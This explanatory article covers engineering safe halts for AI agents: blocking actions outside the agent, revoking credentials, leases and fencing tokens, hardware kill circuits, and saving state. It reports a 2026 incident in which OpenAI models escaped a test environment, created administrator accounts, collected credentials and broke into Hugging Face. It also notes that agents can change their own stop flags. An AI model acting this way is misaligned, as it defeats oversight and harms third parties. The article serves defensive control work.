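# Graceful kill switches for AI systems: saving state, rolling back actions and proving the halt

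## What a safe halt needs beyond cutting power

A kill switch for an artificial intelligence (AI) system stops the system on command. In a factory, one switch can cut power to every machine on the floor. For AI, the term covers anything from unplugging a server to a planned sequence of steps. It came into wider use in 2026. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recounts that a bill on the subject reached the US Congress that July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

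Cutting power to a single site is easy. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026). Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that large systems run across many computers, so there is often no single plug to pull. Even where there is one, pulling it only ends the computation and leaves payments, messages and half-written files as they were at that instant.

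A halt is the whole procedure for stopping an AI system, including what happens to unfinished work. A hard stop is the crudest kind, which immediately terminates a process or cuts power, with no chance to finish or save anything. A graceful halt blocks new actions, settles those in progress and saves state before the system stops.

### What an agent is made of

This matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. An agent has a model at its core, usually a large language model, which takes in and produces text. Engineers call the ordinary software around the model the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) lists what a harness must contain: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; some management of the text that the model sees; and at least one control, such as a limit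 or a check, that does not depend on the model following instructions. Tools, such as a file editor or a bank's payment interface, are the functions through which the agent reads and changes other systems.

In each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model the task and the history so far, and the model returns a proposed action. The harness checks the proposal, calls the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) summarizes the process: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a task, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

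Suppose a purchasing agent in a company's accounts department reads a supplier's invoice for 4,000 euros, enters it in a ledger file as open, and reserves that amount in the company's budget system. It then instructs the bank to pay, changes the ledger entry from open to paid, and emails the supplier a confirmation. The ledger file is on the agent's own machine. The reservation, the payment and the email are external effects, meaning changes outside the system's own memory and files.

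Suppose the power fails after the bank has made the payment but before the agent has updated the ledger. The supplier has received 4,000 euros but no email. The ledger still lists the invoice as open, and the budget system still lists the money as reserved, not spent. The bank's reply was in the machine's working memory, so it is lost. Every surviving file opens normally, and an accountant who checked only the ledger would see an ordinary unpaid bill. After a restart, the agent would see the same thing and might well pay the invoice again.

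Such a cut leaves the model almost unaffected because its parameters, the numbers that training produced, are stored on disk. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the model as a "stateless inference engine", meaning that it retains nothing from one call to the next. The harness loses far more: its place in the loop, the text it had assembled for the model, and any tool results it had not yet written to disk. The hard stop does not affect the systems that the tools reach, such as the bank's computers, which have their own power supply.

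A hard stop can also leave behind data that should be deleted. The server that runs the model keeps intermediate results for the text it has processed. It is often a different machine from the one that runs the harness, so this data can survive if an operator kills only the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit in which such data, left over from work the agent had abandoned, changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the new request contained none of the abandoned text.

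### A request to terminate and a forced kill

Operating systems have long offered both a stop that lets a program clean up first and one that does not. In Linux, an operator stops a running program (a process) by sending it a signal, usually SIGTERM, the termination signal. By default, SIGTERM ends the process. But the programmer can supply a signal handler, a function that runs when the signal arrives and can finish writing a file, close a connection or record where the work stood. The process can also ignore SIGTERM and carry on. According to the Linux manual's *signal(7)*, a process cannot catch, block or ignore SIGKILL, so it has no chance to clean up before it ends.

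*SIGKILL vs SIGTERM*, a guide from the Linux vendor SUSE, lists what a forced kill can leave behind: corrupted files, leaked resources, incomplete transactions, and child processes that keep running without their parent. For an agent, these child processes could be scripts or sub-agents that keep working after the main program stops. A power cut also stops the local child processes, but it is more damaging to files because the operating system stops before it can write its buffered data to disk.

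A process cannot block or ignore SIGSTOP either, but this signal freezes the process without ending it, and a later signal, SIGCONT, resumes it. A frozen purchasing agent issues no new payments and still has the bank's reply in memory. An enforced stop therefore need not destroy anything, though the unfinished work still has to be dealt with and the memory lasts only while the machine stays on.

Administrators commonly send SIGTERM, wait a fixed time, and then send SIGKILL to whatever is still running. The same pattern suits agents, but SIGTERM relies on the cooperation of the program that receives it, and an agent may be halted because nobody trusts it any longer. Asking the model to stop is even less reliable. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* observes that even a convincing instruction to stop is of little use while the agent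 can still use its tools. Something outside the agent therefore has to block it, even if the agent's own software then helps to clean up.

### Four requirements

To avoid the invoice problem, a halt must prevent new effects, establish the outcome of every action in progress, preserve state, and leave evidence that it occurred.

No new effects means that once the operator has been told the system has stopped, the system causes nothing further to happen in the outside world. Common software does not deliver this. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses. He used small programs with no model in them to isolate the framework's own behaviour, and recorded when each effect took place relative to the stop. He counted an effect at its commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer revoke it, such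 as when an email is handed over for delivery. Effects of cancelled runs took place after the framework had reported the cancellation. The frameworks handled timeouts differently. One refused to attach a timeout to a tool it could not cancel, which is sound; another kept the caller waiting past the deadline while the effect still took place; others reported a timeout before the effect occurred. The work is a preprint by a single researcher, and the probes show that these failures exist, not how often they occur. Khan also verified 13 publicly reported incidents, which corroborate the cancellation failure.

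Blocking new actions does not settle those already in progress. If the power had failed a second earlier, while the payment instruction was on its way, the missing reply could have meant either that the bank never received the instruction or that it paid and its reply was lost. An opinion article in Gulf News (October 2026) discusses this case and concludes that staff would have to check whether the payment was pending, completed or still possible to stop. To meet the requirement of a known outcome, a person or program has to make that check for every action in progress and record the answer. If no answer is available yet, the record has to show the outcome as unknown, because a wrong guess could lead to a double payment or an unpaid supplier.

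Preserved state is whatever a person or program needs to continue the work, reverse it or investigate it. A hard stop interrupts useful work as well as dangerous work. ETN's Finnish article *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports two examples from the security company Check Point, a software migration and a customer's service request left half done. For the purchasing agent, the essential state is only which invoice it was handling, which steps it had finished and the bank's reference number for the payment. Larger agents keep state in a working context, a session history, a long-term memory and the server that runs the model, and a copy of one of these may not match the others.

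A safe halt also needs evidence that the agent has stopped and a record of what it did. The agent's own word is poor evidence because language models sometimes report a success that did not happen, which is the problem de Macedo starts from. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues more generally that verification must compare the observed state of the world with the goal and its constraints, not merely ask the same model whether it thinks it succeeded. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest the trouble is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. A hard stop also wipes any log entries still in memory. When the security company CrowdStrike launched a commercial kill switch in November 2026, Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga told Cybernews (*CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*) that stopping an agent was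 not the hard part, and that the harder tasks included "proving afterward what it did". As a partial remedy, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents in enclaves from which they cannot write to the logs, so that a misbehaving agent cannot edit the record of its actions.

### Why the requirements conflict

Harm may continue while a system saves its state. If the purchasing agent is paying a fraudulent invoice for 4,000 euros every ten seconds, a shutdown routine that gives it thirty seconds to finish and save would let three more payments through, or 12,000 euros. An immediate kill would prevent those payments, but the accounts department would have to reconstruct the earlier ones from bank statements.

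Much of this conflict disappears if the steps of the halt happen in the right order. Once something outside the agent has blocked all new payments, the agent cannot start new fraudulent transfers during the thirty seconds spent saving state. The remaining conflict is harder to remove, because settling an action in progress usually requires a working connection to ask the other system what happened. Yet the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to be able to halt autonomous activity at once, where necessary by restricting the agent's network access and its communication with the machines that run the model (interim advice of August 2026, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). After such a cut, the harness cannot query the bank and the model cannot help explain the unfinished work. Somebody else has to make the enquiries,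 through a channel that the agent does not share.

A grace period is risky if an attacker has taken over the agent, because the attacker may also control its shutdown routine and could use the time to copy data or delete traces. Check Point wants an immediate, automatic stop in this case. It considers it much more common for an agent to pursue its assigned task too doggedly and try to use a tool it should not, and there it would rather steer the agent back to permitted actions. Check Point is a vendor describing its own approach, so its estimate of which case is more common deserves some caution, but the distinction is useful. The less an operator trusts the agent, the less time the agent's own software should get during a halt, and the more the halt must depend on state that other software has already saved.

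How much a few seconds matter also depends on how long the decision to halt takes. Axios reports that under OpenAI's current procedure for severe alerts, human responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Ten seconds for saving state is trivial next to a delay of up to half an hour, and avoiding it hardly seems worth losing the records. But OpenAI's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. If a machine makes the decision in a fraction of a second, saving state could become the longest part of the halt.

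### What counts as a safe state

A safe state is a condition in which the stopped system, and whatever it was acting on, can remain without causing further harm. The EU AI Act calls for a stop procedure that lets a high-risk system "come to a halt in a safe state", but industrial plant engineers used the term long before that. The standard IEC 61511-1, as quoted by Schneider Electric, defines it as the "State of the process when safety is achieved". This definition is nearly circular, but it rightly applies safety to the industrial process being controlled rather than to the program that controls it.

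Engineers have not always agreed on what a safe state is. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) compares definitions used in car electronics and finds that most treat it as a condition of the system under analysis, while others mean the safety of the vehicle and its occupants. The paper also cites Hermann Kopetz, who defines a safe state as a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer. Kopetz's definition is the one that matters for a halt. The same literature calls a component fail-silent if it produces no output after a failure. A hard stop also makes a computer silent, but whether that is safe depends on what the computer was controlling. If the steering computer of a moving car goes silent, the car can be left without steering.

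Some systems therefore cannot reach a safe state at once by switching off. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) deals with one such system, which needs a backup that can keep driving after a failure. Each of its safety goals has a fault-tolerant time interval, within which the system must reach a safe state before the failure becomes critical. This interval limits the time available for saving and settling, and its length depends on the object being controlled. A moving car allows very little time, as does a surgical robot with an instrument inside a patient.

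An agent that only drafts letters for a person to send can stop safely at almost any point, but the purchasing agent's safe state depends on the condition of the company's accounts. No payment instruction can still be on its way unmonitored. The ledger entry must match what the bank did or be marked as having an unknown outcome. The budget reservation must stay in place until somebody has checked it against the payment. The agent must also stay stopped. Several of the definitions that Stolte and colleagues collected require a system to hold its safe state and to leave it only after some further measure, such as a reset from outside. Otherwise, a program that automatically restarts failed processes could bring the agent back within seconds, with the invoice still open in the ledger.

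## Blocking further actions in software and hardware

Suppose an accountant notices that an AI purchasing agent is paying fraudulent invoices and orders a halt. Blocking all further payments takes several steps, because the agent may run on more than one machine, hold several passwords and have started other programs. A command that disables only one of these leaves the others working.

### From the order to the forced kill

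The halt controller, the program that carries out the order, first checks that the order is genuine. Otherwise, an attacker could shut down a company's agents with a forged order or restart a stopped agent with a forged release. The controller verifies the order's cryptographic signature, confirms that the signer has authority over the agent, and rejects any order it has already carried out, in case someone has recorded an old message and sent it again. The order must also specify how much to stop. Axios reports that Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. A narrow halt interrupts less of the useful work, but it leaves some of the affected activity running if the operator underestimates how far the problem extends.

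Strict checks on stop orders can delay a stop that everybody would want. The two possible mistakes rarely do equal harm. An unnecessary pause of the purchasing agent delays some invoices, while wrongly refusing an order to stop it may let it pay out thousands of euros. It therefore makes sense to let many people pause an agent but only a few restart it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company is drawing up clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

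Next, the controller refuses new actions. The natural place to do this is a gateway, a separate program that every tool call passes through. The gateway keeps a list of agents that may act, and the halt removes the purchasing agent from it. The model can still propose a payment and the harness can still request one, but the gateway rejects the request. Its log also records the calls it had already let through, which gives the accountant a finite list of actions whose outcomes must be established. Refusal comes early because it is quick and leaves the agent's memory and files intact.

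A gateway only helps if the agent cannot go around it. An agent that holds its own access token for the bank, a string that proves it has permission, might contact the bank directly. The controller therefore revokes the agent's credentials at the services that accept them. Some services keep accepting a token until it expires, so it is better to issue tokens that last minutes, not months. Revoking the credentials the operator knows about is not always enough. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident describes agents that could generate new administrator credentials. In such a case, the operator also has to replace the key that makes credentials valid. The agents had also collected Hugging Face users' credentials. OpenAI had to contact Hugging Face about those, and learned that the company had already replaced two of them.

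Cutting the agent's network routes deals with whatever the earlier steps missed, such as a password nobody knew the agent had. Firewall rules outside the agent's machines block its traffic to everything except the halt controller, if that connection is needed. OpenAI's responders initially blocked all outbound network access from the affected research workloads.

The agent may also have delegated work. A sub-agent on another machine can keep running after the agent stops, and a scheduled job is even easier to overlook because it may not be running when the operator checks. If the purchasing agent has scheduled a script to pay a supplier every Friday, a halt on Wednesday will seem complete until the script runs two days later. The controller needs a register of everything the agent has created. The infrastructure should record each item as it is created, because an untrusted agent may not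 give a full list afterwards. During the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders terminated six pods (groups of software containers) and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by its models, and disabled 311 repositories that the agents were using to exchange messages. They also blocked the test itself from running, so that no scheduler could restart it.

Once these routes are closed, the controller can give the agent's software a fixed time to save its state and settle its unfinished actions. Thirty seconds might be enough for the purchasing agent. The controller has to run the clock, because a program that controls its own deadline can extend it. When the time is up, the controller kills every remaining process or destroys the virtual machine that contains them, then checks that nothing is still running. If an attacker may have taken over the agent, the controller gives it no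 time, and other software settles the unfinished actions.

### Why the block must sit outside the agent

Many agent programs have a stop button that sets a flag in the harness, and the agent loop checks that flag before its next turn. This is fine for a user who has changed her mind, but Khan's probes of cancelled runs showed that it is a weak safety control. An agent that can run commands may also have the same permissions on its machine as the harness, including permission to change the flag.

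Even an agent with no wish to survive may treat a refused call as an obstacle to completing its task. OpenAI found that the agents in the July incident rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that some pursued riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concludes that building controls around predictions of a model's behaviour is a mistake, because no complete list exists of what a model might try. An operator can limit the model's actions, provided that something outside the model enforces the limits.

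How isolated the halt controller must be depends on what the agent can reach. A separate process on the same machine is out of reach only until the agent gains administrator rights there, as OpenAI's agents did in July on machines that were running them. OpenAI now puts high-risk workloads behind two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox (the restricted environment where the agent works) and one in the surrounding cluster of machines. It also warns that models may attack the control environment. The halt controller should therefore run on a different machine, with credentials the agent has never held and no way for the agent to send it commands.

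A block outside the harness has less information than the harness does. It can register a payment of 4,000 euros to a particular account but has no access to the reasoning behind it, so it is poor at identifying fraud. This hardly matters for a halt, because refusing every action requires no judgement.

### When the order cannot get through

All this assumes that the halt order arrives. If the controller crashes or loses its connection to the gateway, an agent that runs until somebody stops it will keep running. A lease instead gives the agent permission to act for a limited time, and that permission expires unless the agent renews it. The purchasing agent might hold a 60-second lease and renew it every 20 seconds. If the halt channel fails, the renewals fail too, and the gateway stops accepting payments within a minute. The controller can also halt the agent deliberately by declining to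 renew the lease.

A short lease stops an unreachable agent sooner, but a brief network fault will also stop agents that were working properly, and a failure of the lease service will stop all of them at once. Such a stop is a nuisance for software that pays invoices, but if a machine cannot safely switch off, the lease's expiry has to start the move to a safe state instead of shutting everything off.

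OpenAI is applying the same principle to its staff, whose failure to respond is also a failure of the halt channel. It is working on infrastructure that will terminate an evaluation if the people paged by an alert do not respond within a short period.

A well-known weakness of leases is that a worker can act after its lease has expired. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains this with two programs that write to the same file. The same problem can occur when a company runs its purchasing agent on two machines and allows only the worker that holds the lease to pay invoices. Worker A gets the lease, checks that it is still valid, and then loses its connection or freezes for two minutes. The lease expires, so the lease service gives it to worker B, which pays the invoice. When worker A recovers, it sends its own payment without checking the lease again, and the company pays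 twice.

Another check just before the payment would not help, because the program can freeze between the check and the payment. Programs pause for many ordinary reasons, such as clearing out unused memory or waiting for a disk, and Kleppmann also lists an accidental SIGSTOP, the signal that freezes a process. The network can also delay the request, as in an incident Kleppmann cites at the code-hosting site GitHub, where packets were delayed for about 90 seconds. A request sent while the lease is valid can therefore arrive after the lease has expired.

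Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time the lease service grants a lease. Worker A received 33 and worker B received 34. Each sends its number with every request, and the payment service records the highest number it has processed. When worker A's late request arrives with 33, the payment service rejects it because it has already processed 34. This works even if worker A has not detected that its lease has expired, and it does not depend on accurate clocks.

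Ordinary software already works this way. Hazelcast, which makes software for sharing data among machines, offers a lock with fencing tokens. A client that stops sending regular heartbeat signals loses the lock, and the outside service rejects its later writes. A demonstration that comes with etcd, an open-source store for coordinating machines, is closer to a halt because the user revokes the first client's lease by hand. The user then lets a second client write. When the first client resumes, the storage program refuses its write because the lease version is out of date.

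In both examples, a second worker has taken over, but after a halt none does. If worker B never starts, the payment service never receives number 34 and will still accept requests numbered 33. The halt controller can prevent this by taking number 34 itself and registering it with the payment service before announcing that the agent has stopped. The service then rejects every request with a lower number, however late it arrives.

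This works only if the service checks the tokens, and a company cannot count on its bank to do that. The company can instead check them in its own gateway and let only the gateway hold the bank credentials. No token can stop a payment that has already left the gateway, so somebody has to settle it another way.

### How many actions slip through

A simple estimate shows which delays are worth attacking:

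actions after onset = agents × action rate × (detection + decision + propagation + finishing time)

Onset is the first unwanted action. Detection lasts from onset until a person or an automated system raises an alert. Decision then lasts until a person or program orders the halt, and propagation lasts until the order reaches every agent. Finishing time lasts from then until the last agent stops acting.

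OpenAI's rule for severe alerts gives real examples of delays. Its monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and its tool use. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, the system pages responders at any hour, and they then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The table assumes that each agent makes one tool call every ten seconds, and applies this rate to one agent and to a fleet of 1,200.

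| Delays counted | Minutes | One agent | 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision window only | 30 | 180 | 216,000 |
| Notification target and decision window | 60 | 360 | 432,000 |
| The same, plus 1 minute to propagate and 30 seconds to finish | 61.5 | 369 | 442,800 |

A single agent takes 9 of its 369 actions during propagation and finishing. If the gateway refuses new actions as soon as the order reaches it, finishing adds almost no actions, because only those already in progress can still take effect. Halving the decision window would prevent 90 actions per agent.

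The rate is an assumption, and the totals count every tool call, including harmless ones. The actions recovered from the real campaign against Hugging Face came at a much lower rate. On his personal blog, Dubach cites Hugging Face's figure of about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days. That is one action every 22 seconds for the whole group of agents, or about 80 in half an hour. (Nvidia's Justin Boitano, quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia’s new platform looks to stop AI agents breaking out of control*, spoke of over 17,000 agents, which seems to confuse agents with actions.) OpenAI's agents would have made many calls elsewhere, and Hugging Face could count only what it recovered. An operator needs the rate of harmful actions to estimate damage, but the rate of all actions still helps to estimate how many log entries someone will have to read afterwards. Neither rate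 measures severity, since a single call can delete a database.

The formula also suggests a different rule, which is to pause the agents first and investigate afterwards. Pausing them ten seconds after the alert would cut the number of actions each agent takes during the decision window from 180 to one. False alarms would then interrupt legitimate work, but how much this matters depends on how well the halt preserves that work. If no work is lost, a false alarm only causes a delay, so an operator who can halt gracefully can do so on weaker evidence.

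### What the July incident showed about stopping many agents

OpenAI's delays before the 30-minute rule existed were much longer. In late May 2026 an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and also saw instances of prohibited internet access. On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI took the affected internal service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted the cyber tests on July 7. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs only on July 19, after another alert, and connected them to the break-in the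 next day.

More than three weeks passed between the June alert and the stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs. The sensors worked, at least in part, but the people who received the June alert did not think it warranted a halt, and those who led the response on July 5 did not understand what the messages between agents meant. The new rule changes the default in this situation. If it had covered the June alert, responders would have had to pause the run, because the activity was real and they could not have dismissed the alert as false.

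OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It bases this claim on a replay of the incident, because these monitors did not run on the evaluations in question. OpenAI also used findings from its investigation to make its monitor better at recognising this type of behaviour, and if the deployed version includes those improvements, the replay will overstate its performance. Axios reports weaker results from Anthropic, which tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks designed for the purpose. In ten trials, the monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time. If no monitor catches an attack, the detection time in the formula has no upper limit.

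The shutdown also took a long time to reach every workload. Responders removed accounts and pods within hours, but OpenAI didn't have reports that all workloads using the model family concerned had shut down until July 23. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference (running the model to produce output) for the research model most responsible and for models derived from it. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which was handling little traffic. Shutting down that version was presumably easy once somebody knew about it, but finding everything that had to stop had taken ten days. A register of running agents is meant to prevent that delay. OpenAI is now developing tools that identify and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or task.

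Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI's own account. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, a period that began after the ignored alert and ended before the containment.

### A cut-off circuit on the chip

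A capable agent might break into the computers that run software controls, however far those controls are from the agent. Some engineers would therefore build the final cut-off into the processors that run the model, usually graphics processing units (GPUs).

In the Princeton undergraduate thesis *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (April 2026), Forzani designed and tested a circuit for stopping an AI model. A trusted monitor outside the system decides when to stop the model and issues a trigger. A small module on the GPU recognises the trigger and disables the chip's computation or slows it down. The module has no software interface that can switch it off. It inspects data moving from the chip's cache (its small, fast memory) to main memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor the model can observe.

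ChaCha20-Poly1305, a standard encryption method, protects the 64-byte trigger. ChaCha20 scrambles the content, and Poly1305 adds a tag that only somebody with the secret key can compute. The module holds the same key and checks the tag, so random data or a forged message has no effect. It also keeps a replay counter to detect triggers it has already accepted. Valid triggers toggle the module's state, so without the counter an attacker could record one, send it again and perhaps switch a stopped chip back on. A fencing token protects a payment service from old requests in much the same way.

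Checking a trigger takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or about 1.4 microseconds on a chip that runs at one billion cycles a second. The cryptographic part would occupy less than one millionth of a GPU's area, so chip area is no obstacle. Forzani implemented the design for two small GPUs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, at register-transfer level (RTL), a description of a circuit precise enough to simulate and turn into a chip layout. The tests confirmed that the module accepts genuine triggers, rejects replayed ones and toggles correctly. They did not involve a manufactured chip or a commercial data-centre GPU. They also could not show how well the module would resist someone with physical access to the chip who tried to read out the key. Anyone who obtained the key could create triggers, because this encryption method uses the same key to create and check them.

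The circuit's speed solves only a small part of the problem. In the exposure estimate, it shortens propagation for one chip from perhaps seconds to microseconds, but detection and decision still take as long as before. Disabling the GPU stops the model but not the purchasing agent's harness, which usually runs on an ordinary processor, and a payment the harness has already sent will still go through. It may also disrupt other customers' agents that depend on the same GPU. The circuit can therefore substitute for the forced kill at the end of the sequence, which is useful when the software that should deliver that kill is no longer trustworthy, but it does not replace the earlier steps.

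### Chips that need a licence to run

Forzani's module acts when a message arrives, so anyone who can block the message can keep the chip running. Under licensing proposals, the chip instead stops unless it receives a new authorisation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers. Once the chip has done that work, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another licence. One purpose is to make stolen or smuggled chips less useful.

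*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes the most concrete of these designs, which limits a chip's use by counting clock cycles. A regulator uses a private key to sign each licence, a small file that contains the permitted number of cycles, the chip's identity and a licence number. When the chip starts up or exhausts its allowance, it looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence. It verifies the signature with the regulator's public key and checks that the licence number is higher than any used before. It then stores the new number so that nobody can reuse the licence. The chip contains only the public key, so taking it apart would not reveal the key needed to sign more licences. The design is meant to be deployable within a year, ideally as an update to the firmware (the built-in software) of chips already sold.

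Such a licence is a slow way to halt an agent. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, a day's allowance is about 130 trillion cycles, and a regulator who refuses to renew it may wait up to a day for the chip to stop. Ideally, the design would let a chip store several licences to avoid needless interruptions, but seven daily licences would extend the wait to up to a week. To match OpenAI's 30-minute window, each licence could cover no more than 2.7 trillion cycles, and the chip could store no spares. A half-hour fault in the licensing service would then stop every chip that depended on it. The delay does let the operator see the expiry coming and save the work in time.

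Firmware is easier to alter than circuitry. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks of different designs throughout the chip, so that disabling a few would achieve little. Authorisation could require cryptographic agreement from several independent bodies. For each authorisation, the chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which are numbers used only once. That is awkward for a data centre deliberately cut off from outside networks, because any outgoing channel might carry stolen data. The design would also take years to reach the market, and longer to replace the chips now in use.

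Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated such ideas by technical readiness. Monitoring or restricting AI through hardware features got the lowest grade, which they define as lacking even a functional prototype. Data-centre controls, such as chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips, got the highest. Forzani later prototyped one hardware mechanism in simulation. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed operating licences for chips in 2024, says versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Nvidia has denied that its GPUs contain any feature that would let the company or a remote party disable them, in a statement that Wccftech quotes from Reuters.

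### Nvidia's watchdog

On September 28, 2026, Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, which has two parts. OpenShell is open-source software that confines an agent on the machine where it runs. For example, it might let the agent open a folder of invoices but not alter or delete the files. Sentry monitors the agent from a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a network and storage processor separate from the one that runs the agent. Nvidia claims that if an agent attempts to leave its software boundary, Sentry quarantines and stops it within milliseconds.

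According to Lockwood's *Vera BlueField-4 STX*, Nvidia's security software for this processor, as of a product launch in May, can intercept file and network traffic and refuse a request immediately. It can also inspect the host machine's memory and report its findings to an external security system. This fits the requirement that the block sit outside the agent's process and outside its machine's main processor. Unlike Forzani's module, the software runs on another computer, which its operator must also keep secure.

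Sentry is also a reference design, a plan on which other companies can build products. The figure in milliseconds comes from Nvidia itself and describes how fast the system reacts once an agent has tried to cross a boundary. The organisation using the agent has to write the rules, as Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* points out, and the platform will not stop a model from being deceitful or making mistakes. If the purchasing agent pays a fraudulent invoice for 4,000 euros with a valid credential and within its spending limit, it breaks no rule. Sentry would let the payment through, and the exposure would keep growing until the accountant noticed.

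## Saving state at the moment of the halt

Once the gateway blocks new payments, the halt controller can start saving the purchasing agent's state. The parts of that state range in size from a log of a few kilobytes to hundreds of gigabytes of GPU memory. Copying everything could take minutes, and a halt may leave only seconds, so the operator has to decide beforehand what to save first.

### What there is to save

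The action log lists the agent's tool calls and the replies to them. The conversation and plan cover the task, the history and the remaining steps. The files include the ledger and anything else the agent wrote to disk. Process memory holds the working data of running programs, such as a bank reply that the harness has received but not yet recorded. Accelerator (GPU) memory holds the model's parameters and intermediate results. Pending messages are those that one part of the system has sent but another has not yet handled, such as an instruction waiting in a sub-agent's queue.

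People use saved state to resume the work, undo it or investigate it, and each purpose needs a different selection.

| State | To resume | To undo | To investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Which steps are finished | Which external effects exist | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Conversation and plan | The task and the next step | Very little | What the agent had read and proposed |
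| Files | The working material | Earlier versions of changed files | Altered or planted files |
| Process memory | Data not yet on disk | Occasionally a missing reference number | Running code and stolen passwords |
| Accelerator memory | Saves recomputation; essential in training | Nothing | The model's intermediate results |
| Pending messages | Instructions still to carry out | Effects that may yet occur | Who had asked for what |

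The log is useful for all three purposes, but it must include the action in progress when the halt began. A harness that writes an entry only after the bank replies will miss a payment that the halt interrupts. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime (a software layer between the agent and its tools) that records each call before making it and adds the outcome afterwards. If the machine fails in between, the outcome stays unknown and the runtime does not blindly repeat the call. Saving such a log during the halt takes almost no time, because nearly all of it is already on disk.

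In principle, a program could rebuild much of the remaining state by repeating the logged steps. This takes longer as the log grows, so *OneBarrier* (2026) combines the log with a checkpoint, a saved copy of system state from which execution can resume. The program then repeats only the steps after the checkpoint.

### What to save first

When time is short, the controller should first save whatever is small and impossible to obtain later, such as the last log entries and the pending messages. The conversation and plan come next because they are also small (a history of a million words takes up about six megabytes). The controller should send these copies to another machine before it starts on anything large, so that the most useful records are safe if the halt ends early.

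Process memory is next, since it disappears when the process ends. Files can usually wait, because they stay on disk as long as nothing changes them. Accelerator memory comes last, because it is the largest item and hardly needs saving for an agent that only uses a trained model. The server can reload the parameters from disk and recompute the intermediate results from the conversation.

Some halts call for saving state in a different order. On a temporary cloud machine whose disk is deleted with it, the ledger file should be saved before process memory. During training, the newest parameters may exist only in accelerator memory, and losing them means losing all progress since the last checkpoint. If the operator suspects an attack, process memory becomes more valuable, because the attacker's code may never have been written to disk.

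### Three levels of checkpoint

Most agent software saves only part of this state. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups 12 checkpoint systems by whether they restore the agent framework's records, the files in the agent's workspace, or the whole machine or sandbox.

LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of connected steps, runs an agent in rounds and saves a checkpoint after each one if the developer has turned this feature on. The checkpoint contains the messages, the intermediate results and the steps due to run next, but no workspace files or running programs. The purchasing agent's checkpoint would include the bank's reference number once the payment round had finished, but not the ledger file.

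Cline, a coding assistant that works inside a programmer's editor, copies the workspace files to a separate Git version-control repository after each file change or terminal command. It links each copy to the matching point in the task history. The copies would preserve the ledger if it were in the workspace folder. Checkpoints of this type generally omit process memory, running services, installed system software and files outside the workspace.

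E2B, which rents out cloud sandboxes for agents, saves the whole sandbox by briefly pausing it and copying its files and memory, including running processes. This snapshot would preserve the bank's reply even if the harness had not recorded it, provided the harness runs inside the sandbox. Some coding agents run their harness outside the sandbox, so an E2B snapshot does not include it. E2B takes a snapshot only when an application requests one, so the halt controller has to request it.

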